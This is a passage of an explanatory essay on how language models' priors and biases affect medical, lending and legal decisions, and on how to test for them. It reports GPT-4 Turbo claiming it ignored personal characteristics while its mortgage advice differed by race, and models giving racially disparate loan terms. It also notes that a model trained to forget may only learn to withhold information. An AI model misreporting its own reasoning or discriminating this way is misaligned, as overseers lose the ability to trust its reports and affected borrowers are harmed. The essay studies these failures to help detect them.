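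Sometimes a model's estimates for two patient groups should not differ, because the record already contains the fact that explains the difference in their disease rates. Suppose a lung disease affects 10% of people who have worked with silica dust and 1% of everybody else. If 40% of a clinic's male patients and 20% of its female patients have done such work, the disease affects 4.6% of the men and 2.8% of the women. A model given only a patient's sex should produce those two estimates. Once the record states that the patient worked with the dust, the estimate should be 10% for either sex. A model that still gives men a higher risk is using sex as a substitute for dust exposure, which is already in the record. Running the counterfactual test with and without the exposure history will reveal this error.

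Published rates can be wrong in the same direction as the stereotype. If doctors often fail to recognize heart disease in women, the records will contain too few female cases, and a model that learns from them will repeat the omission, as von Felten and colleagues point out. A model could then match the recorded rates perfectly and still underestimate women's risk. The counterfactual test can't detect this error. Detecting it requires better data, for example from a study that gave everyone the same examination regardless of symptoms.

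An answer can also change simply because the prompt changed. When Gao and colleagues asked Llama3-70B for the probability of heart failure, its calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.77. Since only 11% of the patients had the condition, the model must have given most of them a very high probability. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt reduced the error to 0.01, and adding race or ethnicity instead had nearly the same effect. No medical fact about sex could explain such a large change, so the extra words probably altered how the model answered. Before attributing a changed answer to an association with a patient group, a tester should add an irrelevant detail, such as the day of admission, and measure how much the answer changes.

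Another check compares a model with its own stated beliefs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) adapted an experiment on people, in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated each person's chance of being the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. The researchers also asked the models for the likelihoods and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been. The same design would work for patients. If a model states that men and women are equally likely to have a disease and that a symptom is equally informative for both, it should not give men and women with that symptom different risks.

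None of these checks covers recommendations. A model might give two patients the same probability of disease but recommend a scan for only one of them. Different disease rates can't explain that, but different risks from the scan might, for instance if one patient is pregnant and the scan uses radiation. Yamin and colleagues' tests of whether actions follow stated beliefs can help find such cases, but a doctor has to judge whether the difference is justified.

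### Deciding, asking or deferring

A system that works with little human supervision also has to detect when it has too little information to decide. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 cases from DDXPlus and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each. Each model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu did not tell the models how much evidence was missing.

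| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. They still disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases in which they had all the evidence. Gemini handed over 3 of the 200 situations and GPT-5.6 Terra handed over 51, so a hospital that replaced one with the other would greatly change its doctors' workload even if its rules stayed the same. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning and left the other models on their providers' default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

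Even when it had the full record, Qwen still asked a question in half of the cases. Its questions also weren't clearly better than random ones. It made a correct diagnosis 44% of the time after an answer to its own question and 38% of the time after a randomly chosen piece of evidence, a difference within the range of chance. Counting only the cases where it made a diagnosis, it was right about two thirds of the time in both conditions.

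Yang and Wu also gave Qwen a simpler choice between making a diagnosis and abstaining. It then made a correct diagnosis in 52.5% of all situations and a wrong one in 16%. With the option to ask, it made a correct diagnosis in 39% and a wrong one in 15%, so it gave up many correct diagnoses and avoided few wrong ones. But in cases with complete evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4%. Many of these cases ended with a question that nobody could answer, which avoids an error but doesn't help the patient.

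The experiment can't show which model behaved best, because nobody had determined the right action for each situation. It also can't show whether the models differed in their priors or in how heavily they weighted different errors, because that would require knowing their probabilities as well as their actions. The prompt described the task as a synthetic benchmark rather than patient care, which could make the models less cautious than they would be in a hospital.

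The choice of cases limits the conclusions about priors too. The 50 cases covered 49 diseases, and only anemia appeared twice. In a real clinic, most patients have one of a few common diseases, so deciding early is often right. A hospital should therefore repeat the experiment with a sample of its own patients, and have doctors record beforehand which cases they would want to see themselves.

Deferring to a person helps only if that person can correct the error. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people without medical training to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of a disease classifier (not a language model). One version was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made people worse at judging when to rely on its advice and reinforced their tendency to ignore how rare dengue is. Doctors might do better, but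 clinicians in the survey that Rodman and colleagues used gave a median answer of 95% when the correct answer was 2%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a human reviewer will notice a wrong prior. Showing reviewers the disease rate behind each estimate would at least give them something to check.

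## Finance: returns, companies and borrowers

A lender can estimate the risk of default the same way a clinic estimates the risk of disease. Suppose an applicant's file contains a warning sign, such as a recent missed payment, that appears in the files of 50% of borrowers who later default and 10% of those who repay. Its likelihood ratio is 5. If 2% of the lender's borrowers default, the prior odds of 2 to 98 become 10 to 98, a risk of about 9%. If 6% default, the prior odds of 6 to 94 become 30 to 94, a risk of about 24%. A lender who declines every applicant above 15% would approve this file in the first case and refuse the same file in the second.

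Like the threshold for a diagnosis, the 15% limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A lender breaks even at 15% if a default costs it about 5.7 times what a repaid loan earns. For an applicant with a missed payment, the decision then changes at a prior default rate of 3.4%. Two models that assume default rates of 3% and 4% would therefore reach different decisions on every applicant whose only unusual feature is a missed payment.

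If the real default rate is 2% and the model assumes 6%, the lender refuses all 108 of 1,000 applicants who have the warning sign, although 98 of them would have repaid. If the real rate is 6% and the model assumes 2%, the lender approves all 124 applicants with the sign, including 30 who default. The first mistake costs the lender about as much as the profit on 41 repaid loans, and the second about as much as the profit on 76. Default rates vary with the type of loan and the state of the economy, so the lender's own recent records are a better source for the prior than what a model learned in training.

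### Leanings among stocks

A prior about a company is harder to check than a default rate, because nobody has a table of correct answers. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving models balanced evidence on 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented reasons to buy and to sell each stock, all predicting a 5% price change. Six other models read equal numbers of both in shuffled order and had to answer "buy" or "sell", ten times per stock.

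The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, while one that chooses by flipping a fair coin scores about 0.25 on average, because ten flips usually don't split evenly.

| Model | Range across sectors | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75–0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
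| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41–0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33–0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34–0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.32–0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The score ignores direction, so a model that always recommended selling Apple would also score 1. Lee and colleagues describe the last two columns as a preference for large companies, but the columns show only that most of the models answered more consistently about those companies. That fits the researchers' own explanation that the training text contains more about large companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) did find a preference in one direction, with seven models consistently favouring particular products, such as Apple's stock.

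In the investment-style test, one side argued that a recent price trend would continue (momentum) and the other that it would reverse (the contrarian view). All six models sided more often with the contrarian view, and the difference was statistically significant in four.

Lee and colleagues then tilted the evidence against the models' earlier leaning. When the models saw only opposing evidence, they nearly always changed their answer. They changed it much less often with mixed evidence, such as two items in favour and three against. When the number of items on each side was equal but the opposing prediction was raised from 5% to 15%, most models changed their answer in fewer than 60% of cases.

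The paper calls this confirmation bias, but an ordinary prior could explain part of it. Three opposing items and two supporting ones leave a net of only one opposing item, which should not overturn a firm prior. Confirmation bias would mean that a model gives opposing evidence less weight when supporting evidence is also present. To separate the two explanations, a tester could compare the model's answer after one opposing item alone with its answer after all five items. The net evidence is the same, so if the model changes its answer only in the first case, its prior alone can't explain the result.

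The researchers warn that their design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which can simply add up the percentages. A current model might therefore pass the test but still prefer certain companies when the evidence is a page of news without numbers.

Models can also follow other people's opinions too readily. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long analyst reports with and without the analyst's rating, and also tested fake opinions. The models' decisions moved towards the analyst's rating when it was included. A rating mostly summarizes its report, so a model that treats it as further evidence counts the same facts twice, like the intensive-care models that gave weight to an earlier risk estimate. A fund that wants an independent view should remove the ratings before giving the reports to the model.

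### Right beliefs and wrong choices

A sound estimate doesn't guarantee a sound recommendation. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three times out of four, and a bad one only once in four. Each model made six choices about the same stock and saw its result after every choice, whether or not it had bought it. After $k$ high payoffs in $n$ rounds, the probability that the stock is good is

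$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}$$

If that probability is $q$, the stock pays $10q - 5$ dollars on average, which beats the bond only when $q$ is above 80%. One high payoff raises $q$ to 75%, and two in a row raise it to 90%. An investor who wanted the highest average payoff would buy the stock only when high payoffs outnumbered low ones by at least two. That condition holds for about 21% of the choices, yet the models bought the stock in 46%.

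Before each choice, the models saw an image and described the memories it brought to mind. Although the instructions said the image had nothing to do with the investment, switching from negative to positive images raised the share of stock purchases by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the Bayesian answer. The models would have earned significantly more by acting on those probabilities.

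Zheng attributes the effect to the text the models wrote about their memories. A cheerful picture of Warren Buffett might lead a model to recall years of rising markets, and that text was still in the conversation when the model chose. Once the analysis accounted for the mood of the text, the image had no significant effect. Images affected the GPT-5 models less than the older ones, and they had the most effect when a model reported low confidence.

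The title's claim that the AI "knows" needs qualification. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image shifted the stated probability as well as the choice. The beliefs were accurate partly because, in the usual order of questions, the one about probability did not come immediately after the image.

The first test that Yamin and colleagues designed for medical decisions would miss this failure. It looks for actions that contain extra information about the true outcome. An irrelevant picture contains none, so a model influenced by it can still pass. A bank has to test for this directly, by adding cheerful or gloomy small talk to otherwise identical requests for advice. If many customers of the same adviser saw the same background material, such as a headline on the app's front page, the errors would push them all in the same direction.

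Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a broader split between beliefs and preferences. They asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, for example whether the model neglects base rates, and six tested preferences. In one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. Then you imagine receiving $2,000 instead and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, you are choosing between ending up with a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

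Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally, with Gemini 1.5 Pro giving mostly correct answers to all ten and its predecessor to two. But they answered the preference questions less rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like, inconsistent answers to five of the six, compared with four for Claude 3 Opus and one for the older Claude 2.

A separate forecasting task tested beliefs about how long a deviation from the average lasts, which matter in markets. Three smaller models expected deviations to persist longer than they did, as people do. Suppose a figure is 20 points above its average and one fifth of the deviation usually carries over to the next period. The right forecast is 4 points above average, but someone who expects three fifths to carry over would forecast 12. The larger models' forecasts were close to correct one period ahead, but showed the same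 error five periods ahead.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that the two kinds of answer diverge because more data and computing power help models find statistical truths, while training on human feedback makes their preferences more like those of the people who gave it. Larger models may also remember the published answers to famous probability puzzles. Telling the models to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Adding a summary of known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, made the answers worse.

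Both studies support using the model to estimate how likely an investment is to do well, and ordinary software to combine that estimate with the risk the client has agreed to take.

### When a preference looks like a prior

Suppose a model has to divide $100 with a stranger, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The model offers $40. This may reflect a preference for fair shares or a prior about how strangers behave. A selfish player who expects the stranger to accept $10 only 20% of the time and $40 95% of the time would also choose $40 over $10, because offering $40 earns the player $57 on average and offering $10 earns $18.

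In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) changed the rules so that expecting rejection could not explain a generous offer. In their version, called the dictator game, a player whose offer is rejected keeps the whole pot, so a selfish player should offer nothing, whatever the stranger is like. Most of the open-weight models still offered close to half, while Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. The models that still offered close to half seem to prefer equal shares, which could have been mistaken for a pessimistic prior about rejection from the first game alone.

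The dictator game doesn't fully separate preferences from beliefs, because a model may not respond to the rules as written. Microsoft's Phi 4 explained its offer of 40% by writing that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance doesn't matter in the dictator game, so Phi 4 seems to have brought in a belief from the better-known version. Cook and colleagues saw that models often recognized the experiment and cited research on it. To estimate how strongly models dislike inequality, the researchers attribute the whole offer to preference, so their estimates would be too high wherever a model mixed up the two games.

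Wording also mattered a great deal. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving away about 6% of the pot when advising the player, but about 51% when it took the player's role in a game described in the third person. A bank that tests a model as an investor and deploys it as an adviser may therefore measure the wrong preferences.

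Patience is also hard to infer from choices, because someone who accepts a poor job offer may dislike waiting or may expect no better offers. Cook and colleagues stated the average and spread of wages in the prompt, so that the choice should depend only on patience. But many models sometimes accepted wages below their unemployment benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify. The estimates of patience are therefore less reliable than those of fairness.

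A tester can use this approach for investment advice. If a model advises a client to sell, the reason may be a prior that the price will fall or a preference for caution with other people's money. Stating the probability of each outcome in the prompt removes the first explanation. If the model still recommends selling an investment with good stated odds, the tester should check for a preference or a misreading of the prompt before attributing the advice to the prior.

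### Forecasts of the past

Banks usually test a trading method on past data. This test can fail completely for a language model, because the training text may include what happened next. A model asked to judge the housing market as of 2007 was probably trained on accounts of the 2008 crash. Its prior for 2007 then already reflects the crash, so a high score is evidence only of recall.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) demonstrated this with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. Given only a variable's name and a date, the model could recall unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and some exact closing values of the S&P 500. The researchers then asked it whether US growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then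 and its real cutoff, and 40% for quarters after the cutoff. The 40% is a rough figure because only about eight quarters had passed between the cutoff and the date of the paper, but the drop is far too large to be luck.

A model may still recognize a company after its name is hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the companies, places, dates and numbers from transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and for Apple it named the right quarter and year in 93.2% of cases. They also mention earlier work in which a model made better forecasts from anonymous headlines than from the originals, apparently because general knowledge about a company distracts the model. Masking can therefore change a result for reasons unrelated to memory.

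They argue on theoretical grounds that a model's correct answer about the past could come from either skill or recall, and that the answers alone can't show which. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because it may be imitating someone who doesn't know. Training a model to forget doesn't resolve this, since the model may only have learned to withhold the information.

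Later work tries to detect the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent success depends on memorization. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines the limits of membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. Even a perfect version would miss some cases, because a model can learn an outcome from other texts. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues more optimistically that economists can manage the leak by choosing the right model and research design.

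The safest design uses events that nobody knew about when the model answered. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by having models estimate economic indicators before their official release. A bank can do the same in five steps.

1. Fix the model version and record its training cutoff. An update during the test could bring in the answers.
2. Ask the model for past values of the quantity by name and date. Exact recall rules out a test on that period, while a failure to recall proves nothing.
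3. Store each forecast, with its date, before the outcome is known. If the system can search the web, save what it read.
4. Make the same forecasts with a simple rule, such as the long-run average or the latest value.
5. Wait for enough outcomes before judging.

A short trial can expose a model that relied on memory for near-perfect scores, but it can't confirm a small advantage. Suppose a model can predict whether a monthly figure will rise with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin flip. It would take 400 forecasts, or 33 years, for that five-point advantage to equal two standard errors. Forecasting hundreds of companies at once is quicker, but share prices tend to move together, so 400 companies in one month provide much less evidence than 400 separate months.

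The same problem affects any attempt to elicit a model's prior for an earlier period. If a lender asks a current model how risky mortgages looked in 2006, the reply will probably reflect hindsight, so the lender shouldn't use it to judge how the model would handle the next downturn.

### Race in mortgage recommendations

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a borrower's race changes a model's mortgage advice. They took real loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Each model judged the applications one at a time, with financial details, which makes the test more realistic than the comparative tasks in which Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between two job candidates.

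In the 2025 version of the study, Black applicants needed credit scores that were, on average, about 52 points higher than white applicants' to reach the same approval rate and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The researchers' earlier estimates for GPT-4, reported by Digital Insurance in 2024, were about 120 points for approval and 30 for interest rates, so none of these numbers may apply to a particular lender's system. Borrowers' names and home cities produced similar disparities when the prompt did not state their race.

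The gap was widest for weaker applicants. With GPT-4 Turbo, approval rates differed by 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 at low ones. A small fixed difference in the prior could produce this pattern, because it changes only borderline decisions. In the lending example, raising the prior from 3% to 4% reverses the decision for someone with a missed payment, while an applicant with a clean file gets the loan either way.

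But the study collected the model's recommendations and not its estimates of default risk, so it can't show whether a prior caused the difference. A tester could ask the model to estimate the risk for both versions of each file. If the two estimates differ, the model either has different priors for the two groups or interprets the same evidence differently. If they match and the recommendations still differ, correcting the default rates the model assumes won't help.

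Race didn't appear to improve the advice. Black and white borrowers in the loan records had no significant difference in delinquency rates. After accounting for credit risk, the racial gap in interest rates disappeared for real lenders and for the models that did not see the borrower's race. It returned when the prompt included race. (These records cover only approved loans, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have done.)

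An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The remaining gap would still cost borrowers money, and a lender who tested only approvals would not detect it.

Bowen and colleagues chose mortgage decisions as their task because strict rules govern these decisions and appear in the models' training data. They don't expect lenders to let a general-purpose model decide on mortgages directly, but if race affects the answers even on a task with strict rules, it may also affect customer-service chatbots and investment advice, where the system often has the customer's name and address.

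### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

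An undisclosed prior makes these reasons hard to give. Suppose a model uses a starting default risk of 2% for nurses and 6% for taxi drivers, and a nurse and a driver have each missed a payment. Under the 15% limit, it approves the nurse and refuses the driver. A letter citing the driver's missed payment would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the nurse was approved after missing one too. The decisions differed because of occupation, and the lender may not know that the model used it.

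The obvious check, deleting the missed payment and running the file again, does not catch this. The driver's risk falls to 6% and the model approves the loan, which seems to confirm the reason given in the letter. To catch it, the lender also has to keep the missed payment and change the occupation, then do the same with the city, the employer and anything else from which the model might infer a default rate. This is much easier with a conventional scoring formula, because the lender can read the base rate and the weight of each factor directly.

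Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reveal bias in its decisions. Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics, but its recommendations differed by race.

A lender can avoid most of the difficulty by dividing the work as MoBayes does, so that the model only extracts facts from the documents and a conventional formula calculates the risk from the lender's own default rate. The reasons in the letter then come from a calculation the lender can inspect. The lender would still have to check the extracted facts against the documents, since the model's assumptions can also affect what it extracts.

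## Law: priors that the rules exclude

A court in the United States must sometimes disregard a prior even when it is accurate. A hospital makes better diagnoses if it uses the right disease rate. But even if nine in ten people charged with burglary are guilty, a jury can't hold that against the next defendant. Checking a model's accuracy won't reveal that it breaks this rule, or that it prices insurance by race where that is forbidden.

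Several legal rules limit which priors a court may use. The Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Kentucky* (1978) that the presumption of innocence gives a defendant the right to a verdict that doesn't rest on official suspicion, an indictment or time in custody. Courts must also decide on the record, and *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) requires jurors to base their verdict on the evidence developed at the trial.

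Judicial notice is a narrow exception that lets a court accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this and gives the parties a right to be heard. Rule 404 limits character evidence. A prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's earlier thefts to argue that he is a thief and so probably stole this time, though the court may admit them for another purpose, such as proving motive.

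Every court has to rely on some background knowledge, since a judge needs no witness to know that wet roads are slippery. The rules apply to facts that a party might want to contest. The other side can object when a lawyer offers such a fact, but has no chance to do so if a language model supplies it from training, because it was never offered in evidence.

### Innocence is not a low probability

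A developer might try to encode the presumption of innocence by telling a model to start from a very low probability of guilt. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, showed why this fails. Suppose a piece of evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Someone who started with a 50% probability of guilt would end just above 99.9%. Someone who treated the defendant as a random member of a population of 200 million would start at 1 in 200 million and end at about 1 in 200,000, and so would still consider him almost certainly innocent despite the strong evidence.

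A realistic prior causes other problems. A juror who reasons that prosecutors rarely charge people without cause has to guess what the prosecutor knew. Some of that information will come up again as evidence, and the juror will count it twice, as the intensive-care models did with their earlier risk estimates. The rest may be material that the law keeps from the jury, such as hearsay.

Tribe was answering Finkelstein and Fairley, who had proposed in 1970 that jurors state a prior and use Bayes' rule to combine it with statistical evidence, for example about a palm print. He argued that the presumption of innocence is a norm about how to treat an accused person, not an estimate of anything. Jurors may privately suspect that many defendants are guilty, but making them put a number on that suspicion before hearing the defence would undermine the norm.

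A tester has no correct prior probability of guilt to compare with a model's, but can check whether excluded facts change the verdict. If adding "the defendant has been in custody since March" to an otherwise identical file makes a conviction more likely, the model is using information it should ignore.

Leaving priors out of a calculation that needs them is no safer. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor multiplied assumed probabilities to conclude that only one couple in 12 million would match witnesses' descriptions of the people involved in a robbery. He presented this as the chance that the defendants were innocent. But as Tribe explained, if 24 million couples could have committed the crime, about two would match, and each would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because of this error.

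### The bus company

In most civil cases the plaintiff needs only a probability above one half, so a statistic alone can look sufficient. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a standard example. A bus hits a pedestrian on a route where 80 buses belong to the Blue Bus company and 20 to the Red Bus company. The only witness couldn't tell which company the bus came from. The prior odds are 4 to 1 that it was one of Blue's, and the testimony doesn't change them, so the posterior probability is 80%. The usual view is still that Blue shouldn't be liable on this evidence.

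The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). The plaintiff showed that the defendant ran the only bus line chartered for the street where the accident happened. The Massachusetts court ruled for the defendant anyway, because "mathematical chances" that somewhat favoured the plaintiff were not enough.

Tribe accepted that a percentage can apply to a single past event. Someone who knows only that Blue has 80% of the buses should be as willing to bet that the bus was Blue's as to bet on drawing a winning card from a pack in which 80 of 100 cards win. But by the end of a trial, the court also knows that the plaintiff has found no other evidence, which also counts as evidence. If plaintiffs are five times as likely to find no other evidence when they have sued the wrong company, the 4-to-1 odds that the bus was Blue's fall to 4 to 5, a probability of 44%, and the plaintiff loses.

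Tribe also argued that if market share were enough to win, plaintiffs would have no reason to look for witnesses. A company with four-fifths of the buses would pay for all the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers drove. He therefore wanted some evidence about the particular accident, or a good explanation of why none was available.

Defenders of statistical proof belong to a tradition called legal probabilism, which uses probability theory to analyze and improve how courts weigh evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes it as a minority view among legal scholars. The defenders' best reply is that in 100 accidents like this one, always holding Blue liable gives the wrong result 20 times, compared with 80 times if Blue is never held liable. Tribe himself thought the civil standard of proof aims to minimize the total number of errors.

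They can add that all evidence is ultimately statistical, which Tribe also conceded. If the two companies were the same size and a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue, the probability would again be 80%, and a court would probably accept the testimony. But the witness's mistakes would fall equally on both companies, while every mistake under the market-share rule falls on Blue. If Blue instead paid 80% of each victim's loss, it would pay the right total, but every award would be wrong.

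The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Tribe accepted that statistics alone might be enough if the plaintiff could explain why there was no better evidence. His argument is strong when more evidence could have been found, but when there was none to find, I expect the argument from the number of errors to be hard to rebut.

Courts haven't been consistent about excluding priors either. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to let juries infer from possession alone that heroin had been illegally imported, unless the defendant explained the possession. About 98% of the heroin in the United States was illegally imported. Unlike a model's implicit prior, this inference was one that Congress had chosen openly and the defendant could answer.

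A tester can use the bus case to look for both problems. The tester can state Blue's share as 50%, 80% or 99% and ask for a verdict, to see whether the model decides against Blue on the statistic alone. The tester can also name real bus companies without giving their shares. If the model then tends to blame the largest company, it may be relying on a market share that nobody proved.

### Lifespans and lost earnings

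Courts do use statistics to predict the future. When an accident ends someone's career, a court has to estimate how many more years that person would have worked. A working-life table adjusts a life table for retirement and time out of work. The expected number of years determines much of the award. The discounted column below assumes a return of 2% a year on money that the plaintiff receives now instead of later.

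| Expected working years at $50,000 | Before discounting | Discounted at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,250,000 | about $976,000 |
| 20 | $1,000,000 | about $818,000 |

Suppose the 25 years come from a table for men and the 20 from a table for women. Both figures may be accurate averages, but a woman would receive $250,000 less than a man with the same job, age and injury, or about $159,000 less after discounting. Such tables also carry past inequality forward, because women who left work to raise children, or who couldn't get hired, lowered the average used for women after them.

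The California Legislature's *CA SB41* amended the state's Civil Code to prohibit reducing damages for lost earnings because of the plaintiff's race, ethnicity or gender. The law covers personal injury and wrongful death cases, and Engstrom and Rabin (2019), in *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*, called it the first of its kind. The ban doesn't cover age, so a court can still expect fewer working years from a woman of 60 than from a woman of 30. The law also doesn't prescribe a replacement table. If a court used one table for everybody with an average of 22.5 years, both plaintiffs in the example would get $1,125,000 before discounting.

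The award alone won't show whether a model applied the forbidden table without mentioning it, because $1 million could mean 20 years at $50,000 a year or 25 years at $40,000. To find out, a tester has to submit the same file many times as a man's and many times as a woman's, then compare the awards. In medicine, the right difference between such pairs depends on the disease, but here the award must not be lower for the woman, even if the tables are accurate.

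Changing the salary can show where a difference between awards comes from. If a woman's award rises by about $16,350 for each extra $1,000 of salary and a man's by about $19,520, the model behaves as if she would work for 20 years and he for 25, at a discount rate of 2%. Assuming slower pay growth for the woman could produce the same gap, so the tester should also ask the model separately for the working years, the pay growth and the discount rate. Deleting the word "woman" from the file isn't enough, because a first name or a period of maternity leave can also reveal the claimant's sex.

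Running any of these tests requires access to the system, which in practice only the court, the insurer or the supplier has. A plaintiff who receives a single award therefore can't run them.

### Names, victims and famous cases

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) measured how much a name alone changes a model's advice. They wrote 42 prompts asking a GPT-4 model released in 2023 for a number, such as the price to offer someone for a used bicycle, a candidate's chances in an election or a starting salary for a lawyer. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a race and a gender, which produced 168,000 answers. Names associated with white men got the best results and names associated with Black women got the worst. Five other models showed a similar pattern.

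The researchers also varied how much other information the prompt contained. Descriptive details, such as a candidate's résumé, sometimes widened the gaps and sometimes narrowed them. A relevant number, such as the estimated value of a car, removed the gaps in most scenarios. One would expect this from a prior, which matters most when the prompt contains little usable evidence. But a model that simply copied the number would produce the same result.

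How strongly a gap between names indicates a prior also depends on the question. An estimate of a chess player's chance of winning is a belief, so a gap in those estimates is good evidence of a prior about people with that name. A low offer for a bicycle could instead come from a view about how hard to bargain.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone treats people differently because of race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy hurts one group without good justification. Salinas and colleagues changed names rather than race, so they describe their results as possible disparate impact.

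The problem persists in newer work. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 answers from six models that run on a user's own computer, each time asking the model to choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race, and the results depended heavily on the sentence. This task differs greatly from deciding a case, but the effect of popularity is still relevant to testing, because a tester who compares a common name with a rare one may mistake familiarity for a racial association.

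Character judgments come closer to what happens in court. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4. The models showed a weaker halo effect (the influence of prestige on judgment) than people do, but a stronger virtuous victim effect (the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them). Results varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

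The virtuous victim effect could come from a prior that victims are usually decent people, or from sympathy, which is closer to a preference. A tester could tell these apart by asking the model to predict a fact, such as whether the victim would return a lost wallet, and then to recommend a sentence. In either case, the model would be using a judgment of character that the facts don't support.

The paper suggests that AI could flag judges' decisions that depart from a baseline in ways that may indicate bias. That baseline would itself be a prior, probably drawn from other judges' decisions, and it would carry over any bias those judges share.

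Some legal experiments measure how far advocacy moves a model's decision rather than the model's prior leaning. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the facts of a case and arguments that another model has written for the parties, and asks how a US, English or Irish court should decide. To find the prior leaning, a tester would also need the model's answer to the facts alone.

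*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. The low reasoning score shows a lack of competence, not a prior. The examiners noticed that drafts from the most advanced models could look professional to non-experts, which matters wherever a person is supposed to catch a model's mistakes.

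False legal answers can reveal a prior if they lean in one direction. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) studied models' false answers about US case law and found a lean towards prominent cases. Models know less about obscure cases because little text exists about them, which explains part of the lean. A tester can check whether a prior fills the gap by looking only at the wrong answers. Suppose a model names the wrong author for 100 obscure opinions. If 40 of those answers name one famous judge who wrote 2% of the opinions in that court, the model is falling back on a familiar name. It is probably guessing if the wrong names are scattered.

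### The AI arbitrator

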